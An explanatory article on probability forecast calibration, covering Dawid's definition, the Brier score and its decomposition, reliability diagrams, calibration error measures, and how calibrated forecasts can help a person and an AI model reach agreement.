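# Calibration: testing probability forecasts against outcomes, and using calibrated predictions to reach agreement between a human and an AI model

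## What a probability forecast claims and when it is calibrated

Probability forecasts are calibrated when events given a certain probability happen about that often. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain. The idea developed in meteorology and statistics, and people now apply it to almost any numerical forecast, from medical risks to the outputs of machine-learning systems. Recent work uses it to show how a person and an AI model with different evidence can reach agreement on a prediction.

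Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and tomorrow stays dry. The dry day does not show that she made a mistake, because she gave it a 30% chance. If she says 70% on ten days, she should expect about three of them to be dry. Rain would not have proved her right either, since it would also have been consistent with one colleague's forecast of 40% and another's of 95%. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

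The US National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines the probability of precipitation as the likelihood that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall during a stated period at any given point in the forecast area. The percentage doesn't indicate how long the rain will last or how much of the area it will cover, though many listeners think it does. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast meant. In New York, about two-thirds chose the meteorologists' reading, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, which treats rain as certain.

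According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, meteorologists take a 30% chance of rain tomorrow to mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in 3 cases out of 10. For the 70% forecast on the evening news, it would be 7 out of 10. This meaning is clear only if we know which days count as being like today.

### The reference class problem

The forecaster might be thinking of all October days, of which perhaps 40% have been wet at her station. She might be thinking of days that follow a wet day, of which 55% were wet, or of days when the pressure had fallen as fast as it is falling tonight, of which 80% were wet. (The figures are invented.) Tomorrow belongs to all three groups, and each has a different percentage of wet days.

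Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group of cases used to calculate the event's frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025) write in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each. The data alone do not determine which class to use.

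Narrowing the class to days exactly like this one would not help, because the class would then be empty. As *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) points out, no two days have exactly the same atmospheric readings. It is also unclear that the frequencies would settle near 70% as the class narrowed. The statistician Philip Dawid illustrates this with a coin toss. Given enough detail about the molecules of the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, the result might become perfectly predictable, and its probability would then be 0 or 1. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid suspects that nobody means information that detailed. But then one needs a principle for how much detail to include, and he finds the attempts to supply one very vague.

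Nobody can measure the "true probability" of rain tomorrow, and philosophers have not settled whether the phrase refers to anything. But we can measure the share of days in a group on which it rained, and compare it with a forecaster's average forecast for those days. If true probabilities existed and the forecaster knew them, the two numbers would be close for any large group of days chosen without looking at the outcomes. (Someone who looked could pick only dry days and make any forecaster seem bad.) A large gap in a large group chosen without looking therefore counts against the forecaster, whatever one believes about true probabilities.

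That leaves the choice of group. The definition of calibration takes it from the forecaster herself.

### The definition

To check a forecaster's calibration, we can group the days by the probability of rain she announced, with the 10% days in one group, the 20% days in another, and so on. We then compare the probability for each group with the share of its days on which it rained. This test follows the definition in Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, to which later authors usually trace the modern concept. Dawid considered a very long run of forecasts and called a forecaster well calibrated if, for any given value, the long-run proportion of rainy days among those with a stated probability close to that value equalled the value itself. He wanted this definition for a theorem about what a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must believe about her own record.

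In symbols, let *f* be the forecast for a day, written as a number between 0 and 1, and let *y* be the outcome, 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value *v* that she uses,

E[ *f* − *y* | *f* = *v* ] = 0.

The E stands for an average, and the vertical bar restricts that average to the days that meet the condition after it. For *v* = 0.7, the formula means that forecast minus outcome averages zero over the days on which she said 70%. Each rainy day among them contributes 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and each dry day contributes 0.7 − 0 = +0.7. If there were ten such days and seven were rainy, the sum is 7 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.7 = −2.1 + 2.1 = 0. If only five were rainy, the sum is −1.5 + 3.5 = 2, or 0.2 per day, which means her forecasts on those days were 20 percentage points too high.

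The formula requires agreement for every forecast value because a correct average can hide errors at individual values. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and 30% on ten others, and it rains on five days in each group. Her average forecast is 50%, and it rained on 50% of the days. But her 70% forecasts were 20 points too high and her 30% forecasts were 20 points too low, so a listener who relied on either was misled. Dawid calls the match between the average forecast and the overall frequency of rain overall calibration, and treats it as a minimal sanity check.

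Nothing here refers to a true probability of rain, as Dawid made explicit. He discussed a rival idea from Harry Roberts, who in 1968 had tried to define the true probability as the frequency of rain on days that were identical in all relevant respects at the time of the forecast. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection. He preferred to think of the forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

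The days on which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain need not resemble one another. One may have had a summer thunderstorm on the way and another a slow November front. The definition addresses the reference class problem by grouping days according to the probability she announced, so her critics can count how often it rained in each group. The problem remains, however, because two equally well-calibrated forecasters may sort the days differently and give 70% and 40% for the same day.

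### Why the standard example is rain

In May 2011 Barack Obama said that, before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, it had been a "55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. Dawid lists the remark among his examples and asks whether the outcome could justify the number. One outcome could not, because testing the number would require counting how often events happened across many other occasions when the same people had said 55%.

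Weather forecasters routinely produce such a list, because they make a forecast every day and a rain gauge shows a day later whether it rained. Meteorologists also began to think about verification early. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, by Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau, cites a 1920 article on forecasting precipitation in percentages. It also includes a small table that groups 85 rain forecasts into bands and gives the observed frequency of rain for each. Brier found that the forecasts and frequencies were related, but that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

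Public forecasts followed in the 1960s. *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965) describes a trial in Philadelphia in which the duty forecaster assigned rain probabilities four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965. Diemer's *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (1966) covers the Weather Bureau's further tests in its Western Region over the winter of 1965–66. The national system started in 1965 according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a review for statisticians, but in the spring of 1966 according to *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). Meteorology soon had very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail, which no other field had, according to the review. When Dawid wrote his definition, he added that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole,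 well calibrated.

### The base rate and the Brier score

Brier's paper lists ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which illustrate two further quantities used in assessing forecasts. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions.

The base rate is the overall frequency of the event, here 3/10, or 30%. Someone who cannot tell one day from another could do no better than to forecast the base rate every day. He would have to estimate it beforehand from climate records, but a forecaster with some skill should do better than even the exact base rate, forecast every day.

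To say whether she beats it one needs a score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so that lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 is the result of being certain and wrong every time. A 70% forecast costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. For someone who says 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions, the three wet ones cost 0.49 each and the seven dry ones 0.09 each:

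(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 2.1 / 10 = 0.21.

Brier printed 0.42 for this case because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every result. Most later users count only the error for "rain". On that scale, a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.22 on the same ten occasions, slightly worse than the base rate of 30%, which is the best constant forecast. The real forecaster scored 0.095, so he evidently used information about the weather that the base rate leaves out. The constant 30% forecast was still perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions, so being calibrated is not the same as having a good Brier score.

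Why square the differences? Brier's worry was that forecasters learn to play whatever system their employer uses to grade them, and end up announcing something other than what they believe. Suppose our forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If she retreats to 50%, she expects 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and announces *q* expects a score of

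(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces the probability she believes. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, she could gain by pretending to be sure. When she believes 70%, announcing 70% would give an expected penalty of 0.42, and announcing 100% would give only 0.30.

### Checking a forecaster from outside

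All of these calculations use only two columns, the forecasts and the outcomes. They do not depend on how the forecaster arrived at her numbers. She may have used a computer simulation, a barometer or thirty years of watching the sky, and she need not be able to explain her method.

This matters when one forecaster is a person and the other is an AI model. Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor and a model assessing a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model uses a long vector of numbers that would mean nothing to the doctor. The doctor has examined the patient and formed impressions that she could hardly put into words, let alone type in. They therefore can't pool their evidence, but each can state a probability.

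The older theory of how two such parties might reach agreement assumes that both reason flawlessly and started from the same probabilities. Roth, in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, objects that this is unrealistic for a human and computationally intractable for a model. An outsider also has little hope of verifying the assumption, because it concerns their internal reasoning. Calibration is a much weaker condition. A hospital that keeps the forecasts and the outcomes can check it for the doctor and the model with the same arithmetic, without knowing how either arrives at its forecasts.

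## How calibration is checked against outcomes

Suppose forecasters A and B each give a chance of rain for the same 100 days. A says 20% on 50 of the days, 50% on 20 and 80% on 30. B gives the same forecasts, except that she says 30% on the days when A says 20%. To check them, we need forecasts recorded before the weather was known, and we have to include every day. Grouping the days by stated probability gives these counts for our invented record.

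| Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | A's forecast | A's gap | B's forecast | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 30% | 10 points |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |

A's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in all three groups. B's forecasts of 30% were 10 percentage points too high.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

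A reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis. A's three points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. B shares two of those points, but her leftmost point is below the diagonal, at a stated probability of 30% and an observed frequency of 20%. A point below the diagonal means it rained less often than the forecaster said, and a point above it means it rained more often. Meteorologists usually add a small bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability, because a point based on three days is weaker evidence than one based on fifty.

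The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, averaged over the forecast values and weighted by how often the forecaster used each:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵥ / *N*) × | *o*ᵥ − *v* |

Here *n*ᵥ is the number of days with forecast *v*, *N* is the total number of days, and *o*ᵥ is the share of the *n*ᵥ days on which it rained. A's error is 0, and B's is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.05.

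The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so B would also have scored 0.05 if she had said 10% on those 50 days. A forecaster who was 5 percentage points off every day would get the same score. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) describe this as the standard measure in machine learning, then criticise it.

### Allowing for chance

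Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely have a record as neat as A's. If we simulate rain independently for each day, using the probabilities she states, all three counts match her forecasts exactly in only about one in 230 runs. Before blaming a forecaster for a gap between forecasts and outcomes, we need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

The usual measure is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the stated probability and *n* is the number of times the forecaster stated it. For A's 30 forecasts of 80%, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. If it had rained on 21 of those days instead of 24, the observed frequency would have been 70%, which is 10 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, below her forecast. In simulations that assume her forecasts are correct, 21 or fewer rainy days occur about 13% of the time, so that result would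 be weak evidence that she is miscalibrated.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. A would need 400 forecasts of 80% to bring it down to 2 points. That would take more than three and a half years at her rate of 30 every 100 days.

B's error is real because we built it into the example, but 100 days are too few to prove it. For 50 forecasts of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, and a calibrated forecaster would see 10 or fewer rainy days about 8% of the time. If B made 500 such forecasts and it rained on 100 of those days, the standard error would be about 2 points. Her 10-point gap would then be nearly five standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

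Chance also raises the expected calibration error. The error uses absolute values, so too much rain in one group and too little in another both add to the total instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used A's three values on the same numbers of days would score about 0.06 on average, which is worse than B's 0.05. Over 10,000 days, her average score would fall to about 0.006. Comparing two forecasters' errors is therefore misleading when their records differ much in length.

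Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding consistency bars to the diagram to show the effect of chance. To draw them, one simulates many records in which the forecasts are correct, computes the observed frequencies in each, and marks the range that contains, say, 90% of them. For A's forecasts of 80%, the bar runs from 67% to 90%, or from 20 to 27 rainy days out of 30, so a count of 21 would fall inside it. For B's forecasts of 30%, the bar runs from 20% to 40%, and her 10 rainy days out of 50 are exactly at the lower end.

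Consistency bars surround the diagonal because they assume that the forecaster is calibrated. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) distinguishes them from confidence bands, which surround the observed frequencies and indicate where the long-run frequencies might lie. The number of points matters when interpreting either kind. If a diagram has ten points with 90% consistency bars, about one point should fall outside its bar even when the forecaster is calibrated.

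The calculations so far treat the days as independent, but weather often comes in spells. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, simulated calibrated forecasts for series of 400 time steps in which neighbouring steps resembled one another. Some of the series strayed far from the diagonal, and stronger correlation tended to produce larger deviations. Bars that assume independence are then too short, so a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated too often. Pinson and his co-authors instead simulate series with the same correlation over time as the real one. They accept that independence may be a fair assumption for forecasts of rain or no rain, since the days that share a stated probability may be scattered across the season.

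### What bins do to the result

A and B each use only three values, so their groups are large. A statistical model might output 71.3% one day and 68.9% the next and never repeat a number. In that case, forecasters usually divide the scale into bins and treat all the forecasts in a bin as one group. NOAA's *Probability Verification* page, for example, uses bins 10 percentage points wide and plots each at its midpoint (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%).

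Errors inside a bin can cancel, as they can in an overall average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 71% chance of rain on days that are wet 79% of the time, and a 79% chance on an equal number of days that are wet 71% of the time. She gives the higher forecast to the drier days, but in a bin from 70% to 80% her average forecast and the observed frequency are both 75%. Plotting a bin at its midpoint can also make accurate forecasts look wrong. If all the forecasts in a bin from 0% to 10% are 1%, and it rains on 1% of those days, the point appears at 5% across and 1% up, as if the forecaster had overestimated the chance of rain. Plotting the bin at its average forecast avoids this.

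The positions of the bin boundaries also matter. Dimitriadis and his co-authors drew reliability diagrams for one method's 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams look drastically different, although they show the same forecasts and outcomes. The diagrams remain unstable even when each bin has the same number of forecasts, typically because several identical forecasts sit on the boundary between two bins.

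Formal tests that use bins can also give inconsistent results. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is common in medical statistics, adds up the squared differences between expected and observed counts in the bins and gives a p-value, the probability of a total at least that large if the forecasts are calibrated. Ziegel's lecture slides *Calibration of predictions* (2025) cite a comparison in which six statistical packages produced p-values from 0.020 to 0.159 for the test, so whether calibration is rejected at the usual threshold of 0.05 depends on the package. In another study she cites, reordering a data set that contained tied values produced p-values from 0.01 to 0.95.

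Grouping forecasts by their exact values, without bins, does not work when forecasts rarely repeat. If A had added a different amount, always less than a hundredth of a percentage point, to each of her 100 forecasts, every day would form its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. An 80% day would have a gap of about 0.2 if it rained and 0.8 if it did not, and the error for the whole record would rise from 0 to about 0.36. More days of data would not help if each day had a new forecast value.

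Błasiok and his co-authors give an example in which the jump remains even with unlimited data. In a weather version of it, half of all days are of a type that is always dry and half are of a type that is always wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. If she instead says 49.9% on the dry type and 50.1% on the wet type, her forecasts are slightly better, yet her expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499. With binning, the error depends on whether the number of equal bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives an error of 0, while an even number separates them at 50% and gives an error of almost one half.

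### The isotonic reliability diagram

Dimitriadis and his co-authors use the data to choose the bins, assuming that the frequency of rain does not fall as the forecast rises. The method starts with each forecast value in its own group, in increasing order. Whenever a group has a lower frequency of rain than the one before it, the method merges the two, until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. For example, if it rained on 7 of 10 days with a forecast of 60% but on 5 of 10 days with a forecast of 70%, the method combines them into a group of 20 days with a frequency of 60%. Statisticians call this kind of fit isotonic regression.

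The resulting diagram is flat wherever groups have merged, and two people with the same data will draw the same diagram. One example, for Niamey, uses the 52 parallel simulations run by the European weather centre. The forecast is the share of simulations with rain. When between 9 and 20 of the 52 simulations had rain (17% to 38%), it actually rained 12.5% of the time. When between 21 and 42 had rain (40% to 81%), it rained 48.1% of the time. Many differences between the forecasts therefore corresponded to no visible difference in how often it rained.

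The method leaves the frequencies in A's record unchanged, because she uses few forecast values and the frequencies already rise with them. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the work, compares the method with ordinary bins in simulations where the correct frequencies are known. The isotonic estimates had the smallest average squared error at every sample size. Estimates from a fixed number of bins generally stay biased however much data one collects.

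This assumption can hide a real error. If the event really did happen more often on days given 71% than on days given 79%, as in the earlier example, the isotonic diagram would show a flat stretch instead of the reversal. The paper's defence is that practitioners routinely dismiss falling frequencies as artefacts anyway. That seems reasonable for a weather model, but less so for a forecaster nobody knows anything about yet.

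### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and his co-authors replace the expected calibration error with the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average amount by which the forecasts must be moved to become perfectly calibrated. In symbols, it is the smallest value of E| *f* − *g* | over all perfectly calibrated forecasts *g*, where *f* is the original forecast.

B's distance is 0.05. Moving her 50 forecasts of 30% down to 20% makes her calibrated and changes her forecasts by an average of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. No smaller average change would work, because her forecasts average 49% and any calibrated set must average 44%, the overall frequency of rain. B's distance therefore equals her expected calibration error. The two measures differ for the version of A who added tiny amounts to her forecasts. Her distance is below 0.0001, because removing those amounts is enough to make her calibrated,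 but her expected calibration error is 0.36.

A list of forecasts and outcomes is not always enough to determine the distance to calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on 50 days and 60% on another 50, and it rains on 25 days in each group. She could become calibrated by saying 50% every day, which moves each forecast by 0.1. But she could also raise 5 of the wet days from 40% to 60% and lower 5 of the dry days from 60% to 40%. Then it rains on 20 of the 50 days with a 40% forecast and 30 of the 50 with a 60% forecast, and the average movement is only 0.02. She could have made these forecasts only if something known beforehand set those ten days apart, and the list doesn't show whether anything did.

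The paper proves that this gap can be roughly as large as the gap between a number and its square, but no larger. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) restates the underlying result that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to determine the calibration distance, and studies how hard that distance is to estimate.

In practice, one can still bound the distance to calibration. The simplest method Błasiok and his co-authors recommend is to add the width of the bins to the binned error. If bins 10 percentage points wide give an error of 0.03, the distance is at most 0.13, ignoring sampling error. The width is added because wider bins leave more room for errors in opposite directions to cancel. With a single bin from 0% to 100%, the check only compares the average forecast with the base rate. They also recommend measures that pool nearby forecasts gradually,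 without bin boundaries, so that a tiny change in the forecasts can only make a tiny change in the result.

### Temperatures and other quantities

Many forecasts are of a number rather than a yes-or-no event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that tomorrow's highest temperature will lie between 14 and 20 °C. If she gives such a range every day, we can count how often the temperature falls inside it, which is called a coverage check. Over 100 independent days, the count should be around 90, with a standard error of 3. The same check applies to the Bank of England's inflation forecast, which the Bank publishes as a fan of shaded bands. In its August 2021 report, which Ziegel reproduces, the Bank expects inflation in any given quarter to lie within the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions.

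Coverage alone can hide a bias. If the temperature misses a 90% range on 10 days out of 100, and is above it every time, the coverage is correct but the forecasts are too cold. A stricter check tests several points of the forecast separately. The forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of staying below, another for 20%, and so on. Pinson and his co-authors count how often the outcome was below each temperature and plot these shares against the stated probabilities. This gives a reliability diagram for a whole range of outcomes, which needs no bins because every day counts towards every point. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the isotonic diagram to forecasts of this kind and to forecasts of averages.

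One can also check all the points at once by computing, for each day, the probability that the forecast gave to a temperature no higher than the one that occurred. Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform. If the forecast was a bell curve centred on 17 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the temperature reached 19 °C, the value is 0.84. When the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the values fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram of them is flat apart from chance variation.

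Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show what the histogram looks like when something is wrong:

- It is U-shaped when the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall near or beyond the ends of the forecast range.
- It has a hump in the middle when the forecasts are too wide.
- It slopes like a triangle when they are consistently too high or too low.

In the example of narrow forecasts, the stated standard deviation is three-quarters of the correct one. The forecaster's 90% range would therefore contain the outcome only about 78% of the time.

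Weather services often produce a forecast as a set of parallel simulations rather than a curve. With 50 simulated temperatures, the observed temperature has a rank among them from 1 (colder than all of them) to 51 (warmer than all of them). If the forecasts are calibrated, each rank is equally likely. The rank histogram counts how often each rank occurs, and its shapes have the same meanings as before.

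A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, as Bröcker (2008) points out in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*. Forecasts that are too warm in summer, too cold in winter and somewhat too wide in both seasons can together produce a nearly flat histogram. Bröcker suggests grouping the forecasts by a suitable criterion, such as the season in this case, and checking each group separately.

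### Amounts of rain

Rainfall forecasts need both kinds of check. A road crew may need to know the chance of more than 1 mm of snow as well as the chance of more than 10 mm. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko, 2025) studies this problem using a neural network that forecasts rain over the next few hours. The network divides probability among 12 classes of intensity, from 0.2 mm to more than 10 mm per hour. The usual expected calibration error for several classes is calculated from only the class with the highest probability, so a model can do well on it while giving poor probabilities for heavy rain.

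Their alternative, the expected thresholded calibration error, turns the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions. For each threshold, such as 1.5 mm per hour, they add up the probability of all the heavier classes. They sort these probabilities into 20 bins, find the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each, and average the gaps over all bins and thresholds:

ETCE = (1/*K*) Σₖ (1/*B*) Σ_b | *o*(*b*, *k*) − *f*(*b*, *k*) |

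*K* is the number of thresholds and *B* is the number of bins, while *o* and *f* are the observed frequency and the average forecast for bin *b* at threshold *k*. Every bin counts equally, however few forecasts it contains, because rain is rare and weighting by the number of forecasts would mostly measure how well the model handles dry weather.

The choice of weights changes even B's error. It is 0.05 when her three groups are weighted by their number of days, but about 0.033 when they are weighted equally, because her mistake is in the largest group. Equal weights also give more influence to groups with few forecasts, where chance distorts the observed frequencies most, so the measure needs a lot of data. Kurki and his co-authors had 47,000 test samples, each covering a grid of 64 by 64 points.

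The uncorrected model had an error of 0.079 and was overconfident. The best correction used a small additional network to flag predictions that were probably wrong, then lowered the model's confidence in them. This reduced the error to 0.060. A simpler correction, which rescales all the probabilities by the same rule and works well in some image-recognition tasks, gave an error of 0.080.

### What cannot be checked

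Calibration is hard to check for rare events because there are few of them to count. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of a flood on each of 100 days, and no flood comes. That would happen 37% of the time if the true daily chance were 1%, 61% of the time if it were 0.5%, and 13% of the time if it were 2%, so the record is compatible with all three. Measuring a frequency of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 forecasts, or 27 years of daily ones.

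Forecasts can also pass the ordinary checks and fail for extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations and looked separately at winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%. The forecasts had to give such winds the right probability on average and, when one occurred, be calibrated about how far it would exceed the threshold. Three types of model, from a simple formula to a flexible neural network, all failed. Training the models with a penalty for these failures improved their calibration for strong winds but made the forecasts of ordinary winds worse. Even this check would not work for a storm that comes once in a century, because there would be too few cases.

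For a one-off event, such as a particular referendum, we can only check how often other events happened when the forecaster gave them the same probability, as with the 55/45 estimate about bin Laden. She might still be consistently wrong about referendums if she has made too few forecasts about them for the errors to show in her overall results.

Some outcomes are never observed because people act on the forecast. A doctor may estimate an 80% risk that a patient will develop sepsis if left untreated, and then treat the patient because of that estimate. If the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the estimate may have been too high. The hospital can compare forecasts with outcomes only for untreated patients, and these will mostly be patients the doctor judged to be at low risk.

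## Why a calibrated forecast can still be useless

Suppose a third forecaster gives a 44% chance of rain on each of the 100 days that A and B forecast. It rained on 44 of those days, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts don't help a listener decide when to carry an umbrella, because she gives the same forecast before wet and dry days. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster well calibrated but clearly useless to anyone who already knows the base rate.

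Ranking forecasters by calibration alone would put her ahead of B, whose expected calibration error is 0.05, even though B's forecasts do separate drier days from wetter ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

### How the Brier score splits

The Brier score ranks these forecasters more sensibly, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why. Take all the days on which a forecaster said *v*, and let *o* be the share of them that were wet. Each wet day costs (*v* − 1)² and each dry day costs *v*², so the average cost is

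*o*(*v* − 1)² + (1 − *o*)*v*² = *v*² − 2*vo* + *o* = (*v* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The last step adds and subtracts *o*². The first term, (*v* − *o*)², is the squared gap between forecast and frequency. The second is the error that would remain if the forecast matched the frequency exactly, because the group contains both wet and dry days.

The Brier score is the average of this cost over all the groups, weighted by their number of days. If *b* is the base rate, the average of *o*(1 − *o*) equals *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average squared distance between the group frequencies and *b*. This gives

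Brier score = Σ (*n*ᵥ/*N*)(*v* − *o*ᵥ)² − Σ (*n*ᵥ/*N*)(*o*ᵥ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The three terms are the calibration error, the resolution and the uncertainty. The calibration error uses the squares of the gaps, while the expected calibration error uses their absolute size. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies for different forecast values are from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is largest, at 0.25, when half the days are wet.

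For A, the resolution is

0.5 × (0.20 − 0.44)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.44)² + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.44)² = 0.0684.

B sorts the days the same way, so she has the same resolution, but her 30% forecasts add a calibration error of 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 44% | 0 | 0 | 0.2464 | 0.2464 |
| A | 0 | 0.0684 | 0.2464 | 0.1780 |
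| B | 0.0050 | 0.0684 | 0.2464 | 0.1830 |

The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare scores from different places. At a desert station where 2% of days are wet, someone who always says 2% scores 0.0196, far better than A's score, without knowing anything about the day ahead. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a base-rate forecast for each group of questions. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a skill score, which puts this comparison on a scale where the reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. With the base rate as the reference, A's skill is 0.28 and B's is 0.26.

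The base rate can be too easy to beat. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 1983–2009. The score adds up the squared errors in probability over all temperature thresholds, so lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.138, against 0.22 for the long-term distribution of temperatures. But a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18, so about half of the forecasts' apparent advantage came from comparing them with a baseline that ignored the trend in the data.

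### Sharpness, resolution and accuracy

Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%, regardless of the outcomes. Suppose forecaster C sorts the days exactly as A does, but says 0% when A says 20% and 100% when A says 80%. C is much sharper than A and has the same resolution, but she is less accurate because she is overconfident. It rained on 10 of her 50 "0%" days and stayed dry on 6 of her 30 "100%" days, so her calibration error is 0.032 and her Brier score is 0.2100.

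A forecaster can also have high resolution and almost no sharpness. Suppose she says 51% before every wet day and 49% before every dry day. She separates the days perfectly, so her resolution is 0.2464, the maximum. Yet her Brier score is 0.2401, barely better than the score from always saying 44%. Someone who took her numbers at face value would learn almost nothing, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to predict the weather without error.

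Language models can have a milder version of this problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models for the probability that evidence supported a hypothesis. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one in roughly three out of four pairs. Their Brier scores were still not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always says 50%, the base rate, because their stated probabilities were biased away from that rate.

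A calibrated forecaster's forecasts equal the observed frequencies, so her resolution is the variance of her forecasts. For anyone else, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, resolution is the variance after the forecasts have been corrected to match the frequencies. Among calibrated forecasters, those whose forecasts are spread further from the base rate therefore have better Brier scores. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the general rule in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. C breaks this rule because she gains sharpness by giving up calibration.

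Gneiting and his co-authors illustrate the need for sharpness with 10,000 simulated forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. Each outcome came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre varied from one occasion to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the centre each time, while a climatological forecaster always gave the same wide curve. Both produced flat histograms under the probability integral transform, so the check described earlier could not tell them apart. But the ideal forecaster's 90% ranges were 3.3 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.7. Gneiting and his co-authors conjecture that following their rule is equivalent to being the ideal forecaster, if the calibration requirement is strict enough.

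### Which calibrated forecaster knows more?

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters by how refined they are. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who heard only A's forecasts could turn them, perhaps with the help of a random device, into calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's.

For example, someone listening to A could say 68% whenever she says 50% or 80%. Of those 50 days, 34 were wet, so the new forecasts are calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.1888 instead of A's 0.1780. Nobody could recover A's forecasts from the new forecasts, so A is more refined. The forecaster who always says 44% is the least refined, because anyone can imitate her. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

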